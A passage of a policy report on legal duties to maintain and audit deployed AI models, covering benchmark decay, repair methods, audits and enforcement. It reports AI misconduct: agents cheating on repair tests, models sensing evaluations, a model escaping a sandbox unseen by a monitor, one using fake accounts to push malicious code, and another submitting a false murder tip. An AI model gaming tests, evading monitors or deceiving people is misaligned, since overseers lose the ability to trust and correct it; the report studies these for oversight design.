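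The first directive changed the instructions around the software but left the software alone, and a developer would probably start the same way with a faulty chatbot. This is acceptable as a temporary repair, but a law that prescribes a temporary repair should also set a date by which the developer must either make a permanent one or show that none is needed.

Directives are most useful when many operators run the same product. A hosted model usually has one developer maintaining it, so an order about its faults would be closer to a repairs notice. Directives suit open-weight models better, because dozens of companies may offer the same model to the public. A regulator could order all of them to install a correction, but allow an approved alternative for a company whose adapted version needs a different one.

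The US medical-device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can approve some changes to a device in advance. Manufacturers normally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the law changed in 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application instead. For AI software, the plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without further authorisation, provided each one passes the agreed tests.

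Heritage partnership agreements likewise settle in advance which works an owner can carry out. An agreement for an old aerodrome mainly has to describe the works, since anyone can see afterwards whether the owner put up the right partition. But a plan for maintaining an AI model also has to include tests, because retraining the model in the same way on new data may improve it one month and damage it the next.

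For the medicines chatbot, such a plan could allow weekly updates to a database of drug interactions and regular retraining of the filter, as long as the system passed the 3,000-question test each time. It would not allow the developer to add a web browser. It would also be of little use for unforeseen faults, which urgent repairs often address. The FDA can negotiate a plan when a manufacturer seeks permission to sell a device, as many devices require. A regulator of general chatbots would have to create a similar opportunity, perhaps when a developer registers its system.

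### How quickly tests and repairs become outdated

An outcome rule needs a test of whether the outcome has been achieved, and in 2026 one of the best-known tests of AI models publicly failed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after expert engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three people checking each. Other developers soon adopted it as a standard measure.

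OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified 18 months later, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. OpenAI's reviewers audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Even if every problem outside the audit was sound, roughly a sixth of the whole set was flawed. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could also recall details of some problems or their official solutions from training.

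OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, instead. It then audited that test too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July, less than five months after the recommendation, and few legislatures could have amended a statute in that time.

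Progress on the older test, SWE-bench Verified, had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A developer whose models are improving more slowly on a test has some interest in blaming the test. But OpenAI published detailed examples that others can check, and the research group Epoch AI also labels the test as flawed. Still, a regulator that relied on a test should decide for itself when to retire it, or companies could discard tests as soon as they became inconvenient.

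The most common flaw found in the audit should worry anyone drafting an outcome rule, because tests meant to measure a result had unintentionally prescribed a method. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the problem description didn't specify. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

Repair methods are also changing quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to repair ten measurable faults in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each one in about half an hour on a single chip,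 and shared the results. Anthropic, whose Claude model powered the agents, reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original scores and perfect ones. Five months earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had introduced another agent that repaired safety faults with little human help.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten faults, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it would on a repeat.

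For a drafter, how the agents found their methods matters more than who won. On jailbreaks, they switched from training the model on example answers to training it on comparisons between better and worse answers, once the comparisons worked better. A law that required the first technique would have ruled out an improvement the agents found in less than two days.

In another comparison, 30 searches began from a human idea that the agents could later abandon, and 30 began wherever the agents liked. The two sets did about equally well. This suggests that a prescribed starting point need not do much harm if developers can abandon it when something else works better.

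The agents did, however, have to describe each method in writing before they saw its results, and they could not train on the test questions. A separate program scored a method only after a monitor had approved its exact code. Chen and colleagues left the choice of repair open but prescribed how the agents recorded and tested it. It would be good for a maintenance duty to do the same.

Their results also suggest how to stop developers gaming an outcome rule. Agents that worked towards a single test produced repairs that did not carry over to other tests, so a regulator should use several tests and keep at least one secret. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a luckier score. A developer could do the same, and an unsafe system with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck will more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts. The law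 should therefore make developers record every run, including failures.

A model might also learn to behave well only when it detects a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions during official tests. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that made a model more aware of being tested.

These results apply to faults that already have a good test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, so a developer should not treat the repairs as permanent.

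### A signature scheme that lasted two years

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a mathematical way to prove that a file, such as a software update, is genuine and unaltered. It was designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. In May 2026, after two years of expert review, it reached the third round of a NIST competition for new standards (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

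In July, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a serious weakness in the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, working with one researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The work cost about $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the expected computation needed to break HAWK's smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

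A maintenance law could reasonably require developers to sign their patches, so that whoever installs one knows it is genuine. If the statute had named the signature scheme HAWK, it would have needed an emergency amendment when a flaw was found in the scheme. But Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a blog post for the security company Entrust, argues that the evaluation process worked as it should. This is a fair point, because nobody was using HAWK yet and its designers had published the details so that others could attack them.

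Cryptography also needs shared methods, because checking a signature requires the same scheme that was used to make it. A cryptographic method should be prescribed only after people have had a proper chance to break it, and the regulator should be able to withdraw it within days.

Approving new methods could take longer than developing them. In the same project, Anthropic's model took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was right. If developers start submitting many AI-designed repairs, a regulator that has to approve every alternative method in advance could delay many good repairs.

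### What a hundredfold change in two years means

To judge whether frequent revision could keep prescribed methods up to date, people will be tempted to use a figure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and use the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

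If a regulator revised a standard every 24 months, there would be about 6.7 doublings (24 ÷ 3.6) between revisions, which is roughly a 100-fold increase. Yearly revision would cut the increase to about tenfold, and revision every six months to about threefold.

The hundredfold figure is approximate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. But small differences compound, so a doubling time 10% shorter or longer would make the two-year increase about 170-fold or 67-fold.

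More importantly, it measures what models can do, mostly in software, not how well a repair works. Rolling back to an earlier version, for example, will work as well in 2028 as it does now. Even as a measure of ability, it must be interpreted carefully. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

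Progress is also uneven across the jobs that maintenance involves. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The agents in the August experiment were good at improving a model's scores on tests that people had chosen for them, but for now people still have to write the questions about medicines.

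More capable AI threatens methods that have to work against a model or someone using one, but not methods without an adversary, such as keeping a log of past versions. Fraudsters get better tools for evading filters, models learn the answers to public tests, and attackers can search for flaws in signature schemes at a cost few could have matched a year ago. Methods that face an adversary need review at least once a year, and immediately when someone shows that one has failed.

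Nobody has measured how long AI repair methods stay useful. A regulator could record when it adopts each method and when somebody first shows that the method no longer works or that another works better. After a few years, it would have a much better basis for setting review dates than METR's doubling time.

### Which tasks suit fixed methods

The best reason to prescribe some methods is that a reluctant developer cannot easily dispute whether it has followed them. A developer required to write a maintenance plan can write a weak one, and one required to pass a test can spend months disputing whether the test is fair. A rule to keep a copy of last month's version of the model leaves less room for dispute, because it is easy to check whether the copy exists. Small developers may also find it cheaper to follow a clear instruction than to pay a consultant to work out what the law requires.

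Version records are well suited to prescribed methods. For every change, the law could require the developer to keep the weights, instructions, filters and tool permissions, along with the date and the reason for the change. The developer should also store a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that will almost certainly be different if anyone alters the file. The statute should leave the choice of fingerprinting technique to a list that the regulator can amend, because a technique can become unsafe. SHA-1, once a standard technique, is no longer safe, because researchers showed in 2017 that they could create two different files with the same fingerprint.

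Rollback needs a slightly different rule. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic update in about a day because it still had the previous version of GPT-4o. The law could require every developer to keep an earlier version ready and to rehearse switching to it, say every six months. It should not require a rollback whenever a fault appears, since the earlier version may have a worse fault.

An incident log should record when the fault appeared, which version was running, what the developer did and what later tests found. Under the UK's voluntary AI cyber security code, organisations should already log what their systems do. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so a compulsory log needs limits on what it contains and how long the developer keeps it.

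The table sorts the main maintenance tasks by how far the law should prescribe them.

| Task | Suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recording each version | Method rule | The task hardly changes and is easy to check |
| Logging incidents and every test run | Method rule, with limits on personal data | Developers could otherwise leave out their failures |
| Keeping an earlier version ready | Method rule, including rehearsals | It works for almost any model, if the developer prepared for it |
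| Signing patches and fingerprinting files | Method from a list the regulator can change within days | Everyone needs a shared technique, but any technique may fail suddenly |
| Comparing a patch with earlier versions | Fixed procedure with changing questions | Models may learn the answers to old questions |
| Correcting a known fault | Outcome rule | Somebody can measure the result, and the best repair varies |
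| Correcting an open-weight model that many companies run | Directive with approved alternatives | They share the fault but may have adapted their copies |
| Choosing training methods and designing filters | No method rule | Better techniques appear too often |
| Looking for unknown faults | The developer's own plan, with minimum contents | There is nothing yet to measure |

For known faults, a developer should be free to choose its repair as long as the system passes the test. Where the law prescribes a method, the regulator should have a short deadline, such as 30 days, to answer a request to approve an alternative. Because some users will not be able to wait that long, a draft could add: "A developer may depart from a prescribed method without approval where following it would leave users in serious danger, if it notifies the regulator within 24 hours and keeps a record of the method it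 used instead."

Methods that have to work against attackers or improving models should also expire after a year unless the regulator renews them. Officials would then need a reason to keep an old method, whereas those who wrote the password rules could keep them by doing nothing. The minimum standard for dangerous answers should stay in force when a method expires, so that a missed renewal doesn't leave users unprotected.

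## Inspecting and auditing deployed models

English law sets no deadline for inspecting a listed building. Council officers have a right of entry to check its condition but no legal duty to use it, so a Grade II house that looks well kept from the street can go for decades without an official seeing the roof timbers. The Heritage at Risk Register doesn't fill the gap, since it leaves out most Grade II buildings outside London. If a duty to maintain AI models also lacked required inspections, a regulator would have to rely on the developer's own account of its logs, rollback rehearsals and test results. Two other British regimes, one for churches and one for reservoirs, do require scheduled inspections.

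### Churches every five years, reservoirs every ten

The Church of England has required regular inspections of its churches since 1955. An architect or chartered surveyor must inspect each one at least every five years. The parochial church council, the elected body that looks after a parish's building and money, appoints the inspector after taking advice from the diocese. The inspector's report describes the state of the building and ranks the repairs by urgency. It goes to the archdeacon, who can arrange an inspection if the parish fails to.

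The report does not itself oblige the parish to repair anything. Church law already makes the council responsible for repairing the building, but a council with £3,000 in the bank cannot afford to replace a £200,000 roof, so the roof will keep leaking however accurate the report is. There is little evidence that the inspections work. Hundreds of places of worship are on the at-risk register, including many that the Church inspects. From 2018 to 2020 the government funded a pilot in Greater Manchester and Suffolk that gave places of worship small repair grants and maintenance advice, which suggests that ministers thought reports alone were not enough.

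Reservoir law goes further. Dam failures in Wales and Scotland killed more than 20 people in 1925, and Parliament passed the first reservoir safety law in 1930. Under its successor, the Reservoirs Act 1975, an independent civil engineer from a government-approved panel must inspect every high-risk reservoir in England at least once every ten years. A reservoir is high-risk if an uncontrolled escape of water could endanger life. If the engineer recommends safety works, the owner must carry them out by the date in the report. An owner who disagrees can take the dispute to a referee. If the owner does nothing, the Environment Agency can do the works and charge the owner. A separate supervising engineer monitors the reservoir between inspections and can call for an early inspection.

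No dam failure in Britain has killed anybody since 1925. Better design must be part of the reason, and inspection has not prevented every failure. In August 2019 part of the spillway at Toddbrook Reservoir in Derbyshire collapsed after heavy rain, and about 1,500 people had to leave the town below. An engineer had inspected the reservoir the previous November. The independent review attributed the collapse to the spillway's poor design, made worse by intermittent maintenance.

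A drafter should copy the binding recommendation and the second engineer, but not the ten-year inspection interval. Dams change slowly, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 was in service for only a year.

### What an auditor would examine

An auditor who arrives at the company behind the medicines chatbot six months after the last visit would have six things to examine, some of which need much deeper access than others.

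| Item | What the auditor checks | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Live version | Whether the weights, instructions, filters and tools in service match the developer's records | The running system and the stored fingerprints; no copy of the weights |
| Changes since the last audit | Whether each patch had the tests that the law requires for its type | The change log, and earlier versions that the auditor can run |
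| Incidents | Whether the log is complete, and when the developer could first have known | The log, user complaints and a sample of real conversations |
| Test results | Whether the scores can be reproduced, and whether failed runs are in the record | Every run, the scoring program, and permission to ask new questions |
| Monitoring | Whether a planted fault sets off an alert, and how soon | The working monitoring system and the staff who answer its alerts |
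| Unfinished repairs | How old each one is, and what protects users meanwhile | The list of known faults and the engineers responsible |

The auditor would first confirm which version is live, because the other checks mean little if they test a version the public doesn't use. An outsider who can only type questions into the chatbot cannot tell whether the developer switched off a filter last week. Conversation samples are the most sensitive item, so the auditor could read them on the developer's premises, with names and other identifying details removed.

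Monitoring is the hardest item to check. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tracks how easily a monitoring program could catch a model doing something it shouldn't. It finds that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

In one experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. It was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly every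 escape that needed the most complicated steps.

Reading the model's reasoning as well would help, but perhaps less than it used to. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. So an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a model's written reasoning can't assume that it includes the important thinking. Planting a fault and timing the alert avoids that problem because it tests the monitoring directly.

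### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The August 2026 edition covered misalignment, which here means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition.

METR's review of that judgement came out in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess the company's argument but not inspect its systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but it made no cuts, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions in response to the company's comments.

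Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. This is like a surveyor reporting that a loose chimney is safe because the weather has been calm. The conclusion may be correct, but it will not hold for long if the next model is much more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Its public version left out examples that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Under weak monitoring, a model that misbehaves unobserved can have the same clean record as one that behaves well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself acknowledges that the models may have stronger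 hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

METR had much better access for a second review, in November, of a different part of the report. It saw a private version and extensive other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI doing AI research. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access helped. Still, an outside auditor should be able to find out whether a company has crossed its own threshold.

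### What a passed test is worth

AISI tested how a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 behaved when it had a chance to misbehave. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 such trials and sees no misbehaviour. Taken at face value, this is good evidence that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the trials, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Seeing no misbehaviour in 40 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

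A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. The auditor can check for this by comparing the runs in which the model wrote that it suspected a test with the rest, though 40 runs are too few to reveal a small difference. Some models may also suspect a test without writing it down.

Experts who have seen the same evidence can disagree about why a model's behaviour improved. In an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they were aware of being tested.

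This problem affects the medicines fault less. A question about two tablets looks the same whether a worried parent or an auditor types it, and a model that lacks the answer cannot give a better one just because it detects a test. A passed test is therefore still fairly good evidence about everyday faults like this one, if the questions resemble real ones. Where the fault is that a model breaks a rule it could have followed, the law should treat a pass as weak evidence and make the developer rely more on hard limits, such as sandboxes that the auditor has tried to break.

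### When to audit

An advantage of auditing on fixed dates is that nobody has to notice a problem first. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points to a gap in the company's classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, that affected protection against known chemical and biological weapons and went unnoticed for eleven months. If audits had taken place every six months, at least one would have fallen within that period, and an auditor who tried some forbidden requests on the live system would have had a chance to find the gap.

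Preparing records for an outsider may also help uncover problems. The fourth of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents came to light only because staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR.

Audits at fixed intervals also cover old models. METR (2026) favours assessing a whole company periodically over assessing one model at its release, and the periodic approach is better for a maintenance duty.

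But a lot can go wrong between visits, so the law could also require audits after certain events, as reservoir law does when the supervising engineer calls for one. The EU Code of Practice has a similar rule for developers' safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident, a near miss or a major change that could make a risk unacceptable. A drafter would have to define the triggers narrowly, so that further training or new tools would prompt an audit but a reworded instruction would not.

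An incident can trigger an audit only once somebody knows about it. In July 2026 that took a long time.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

During a test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police and asked the public for help with unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about one of the killings, although it had none.

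Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The tip had gone into spam, so it probably wasted little time, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police's reminder that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

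A periodic audit would probably not have found the tip sooner. With audits every six months, an incident on a random day has about a 44% chance of falling within 81 days of the next audit. With yearly audits, the chance is about 22%. Even then, an auditor who read 10,000 transcripts chosen at random from a million would have only a 1% chance of reading the right one. An audit triggered by the incident would have done no better, because it could not have started before October.

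An audit in the spring might have prevented the incident, though, if the test was already running or planned by then. An auditor who asked how the test worked would have learned that a model was inventing tasks for itself on randomly chosen live websites, with nothing to stop it pressing "submit". The danger would have been clear without reading any transcripts. The obvious recommendations would have been to block form submissions, or at least to have a person check them every day.

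So periodic audits are a poor way to catch a single bad act, but they are fairly good at showing whether anyone would notice one. The audit rules should therefore make auditors spend more time on test set-ups, permissions and alerts than on reading old transcripts. The developer, or somebody like the supervising engineer who is there all year, has to do the daily monitoring.

### Current proposals for outside evaluation

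The EU Code gives outsiders access mainly to the model. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access that includes their most advanced versions and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They must publish how they choose evaluators, and they may not retaliate against anyone who tests in good faith and discloses the results responsibly. This access helps evaluators find faults, but they cannot see the patch history or the list of unfinished repairs, so their testing falls well short of an audit.

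The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, comes much closer to one. It would make large frontier developers hire a third party every year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Department of Commerce. This body would judge both whether the framework was good enough and whether the developer had followed it. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

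The bill sensibly combines reports on a fixed schedule with reports triggered by events. If the verifier decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a new report. The government could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification to a model. The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems.

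The bill's approach to methods deals with this report's main question better than most statutes do. *FRONTIER* prescribes no tests. Each verifier would propose its own and explain how it would keep them up to date, and the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if changes in technology made its methods obsolete. Nobody would have to amend the Act when a benchmark failed, but the scheme would depend on the licensing office having staff who could recognise an obsolete method.

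The bill has two weaknesses as a basis for a maintenance duty. First, it covers only catastrophic risks, so a verifier could report every six months for years without mentioning the medicines fault. Second, a verifier's recommendation would not bind the developer in the way a reservoir engineer's does. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was adequate. Regulations under the bill could make corrective action mandatory in some circumstances, but the bill does not specify which.

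A maintenance duty could instead copy reservoir law, with a clause such as: "An approved auditor must examine each covered system at least every six months, and within 30 days of a serious incident, further training or the addition of a tool that can act on outside systems. The developer must carry out any repair that the auditor identifies as necessary for safety by the date in the auditor's report, unless it refers the matter to the regulator within seven days." The developer would still choose how to make each repair.

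Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out another plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would legally require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Much of this concerns models that don't exist yet. The evaluators inside the labs are the part most relevant to maintenance, provided they spend some of their time on models already in service.

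Anthropic's position on legislation is not entirely settled. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic draft bill as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that was stronger in some ways, weaker in others, and would have overridden much state law.

Researchers have asked for more than any of these. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The top level is well beyond what anyone can do today. A maintenance duty could start at the lowest level and let the regulator raise it for systems with the most users.

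### Who would do the auditing?

Anthropic began embedding evaluators before any law required it. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October the company gave six people from METR desks, company hardware and almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis that the six publish.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts people from the labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to step aside. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

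The last point is the strongest, and legislation could deal with it by giving auditors a right of access that the developer cannot revoke. Social ties are harder to regulate. The FRONTIER Act would forbid financial interests between a developer and its yearly auditor and stop the developer from making payment depend on the result, but it would not cover ties between friends or former housemates. The field is so small that banning everybody with a friend at a frontier lab might leave no competent auditors. A better rule would make auditors declare close personal ties, keep them off audits of companies where they have such ties, and rotate the rest every few years. The regulator should also assign the auditor. Reservoir owners can choose any engineer on the official panel, but there are many reservoirs and no single owner dominates the engineers' work, whereas an AI auditor might have only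 a handful of possible clients.

There is a shortage of auditors, but it may be smaller than it sounds. If 15 companies each had two audits a year, and each audit took six people eight weeks, the work would take 1,440 person-weeks, or about 31 full-time auditors. It would be hard to find 31 people who understand frontier models and don't want to work for the companies that build them. The FRONTIER Act allows for a slow start, because the duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the government had licensed one with capacity to take the work. The Act would also require Congress's auditors to report every year on how many verifiers there were and how independent they seemed. A maintenance duty could begin with the few systems that have the most users and expand as more auditors qualified.

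Developers' worries about confidentiality are reasonable, since an auditor with access to the change log would learn how a company trains its models, which its competitors would pay to know. But secrecy can leave the public with very little evidence for an auditor's conclusions. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions, as its agreement with Anthropic allowed. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster.

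The usual answer is to write a full version for the regulator and a shorter one for everybody else. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach, letting developers redact trade secrets and security details from the public version if they describe and justify what they removed. Officials can challenge a redaction that goes too far. Most everyday faults would require little redaction. A public summary could state how many dangerous answers the auditor got to 3,000 questions about medicines, and how long the oldest unfinished repair had been waiting, without revealing to competitors anything about how to train a model.

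## Enforcing the duty and paying for it

Suppose the medicines chatbot's developer misses an auditor's deadline to correct its dangerous answers. If the owner of a listed building similarly failed to make repairs, a council could warn the owner, list the repairs needed, bring in its own builders, bill the owner and eventually buy the building. An AI regulator could copy some of these steps almost unchanged, but not those that require someone other than the owner to do the work.

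### Which building powers would work on a model

| Step for a building | Equivalent for a model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Letter naming the fault and a date | Yes |
| Repairs notice | Order naming each fault, its deadline and the test the repaired system must pass | Yes, but without a list of works |
| Urgent works | Order to disconnect a tool, block a topic or limit access | Partly, because the developer has to carry it out |
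| Works in default | The regulator patches the model | Only for open-weight models |
| Recovery of costs | Charge for investigating and testing | Partly |
| Compulsory purchase | Transfer of the weights to a new operator | Rarely |

A warning costs almost nothing, and Liverpool's experience suggests that many owners respond to one. The repairs notice would need a large change to work for AI models. A council officer can look at a roof and list the slates to replace, but an AI regulator can see that a chatbot gives bad answers without knowing which patch would fix them. The regulator's order should therefore specify the result and let the developer choose the patch.

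In an emergency, a council can put up scaffolding even if the owner objects. A regulator cannot access a developer's servers, so it would have to order the developer to act within hours. Like urgent works, the order should be limited to what is needed to stop the danger. It should lapse after a few weeks unless the regulator renews it.

Works in default are the hardest step to copy. To patch a hosted frontier model, a regulator would need the weights, many specialised chips and people who understood how the developer had trained it. The EU's AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose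 models by 2030. A team of that size could test models and question their developers, but it could not take over repairing several companies' models. Keeping a second copy of the weights in a government building would also increase the risk of theft.

With open-weight models, a regulator could hire specialists to correct the published weights, release the corrected version and bill the original developer. The experiment described earlier, in which AI agents repaired small open models within 48 hours, suggests this might be affordable for narrow faults. But nobody would have to install the corrected version, and a withdrawal order would not reach copies already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes this loss of control.

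Compulsory purchase would mean transferring the weights to a new operator, as a council passes a derelict listed building to a preservation trust. The operator would also need the developer's engineers and software, and the public seldom has an interest in keeping a particular model running. An exception might arise if a developer went bankrupt while hospitals relied on its model. The administrator could then sell the weights to a company willing to take on the maintenance duty, and the regulator should have a say in choosing the buyer.

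For a hosted model whose developer will not repair it, the realistic last resort is to restrict the model or withdraw it.

### What the European Commission can do

The Commission has had such powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, but a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission would therefore need to be careful when fining small developers.

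*Article 93* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

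A maintenance law should copy this last arrangement. The developer, which knows the model best, proposes the repair, and its proposal becomes an order that the regulator can enforce. This sets a definite method for repairing this one fault without writing it into a statute. But Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, so it would probably not help with the medicines fault.

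The Commission has not yet used the stronger powers in a major case. The AI Act Service Desk describes technical compliance dialogues with developers in the year before August, roughly equivalent to a conservation officer's friendly letters. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about AI agents that had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg has since reported that formal investigations could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

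Some legal experts doubt that the Commission can act on these cases, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Anyone drafting a maintenance duty can avoid this dispute by stating that a test connected to the live internet counts as deployment.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government went much further. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day.

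Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable's filters. In response to these prompts, Fable identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

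The department relied on export control law, which the government had not used in this way before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department's published advice had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

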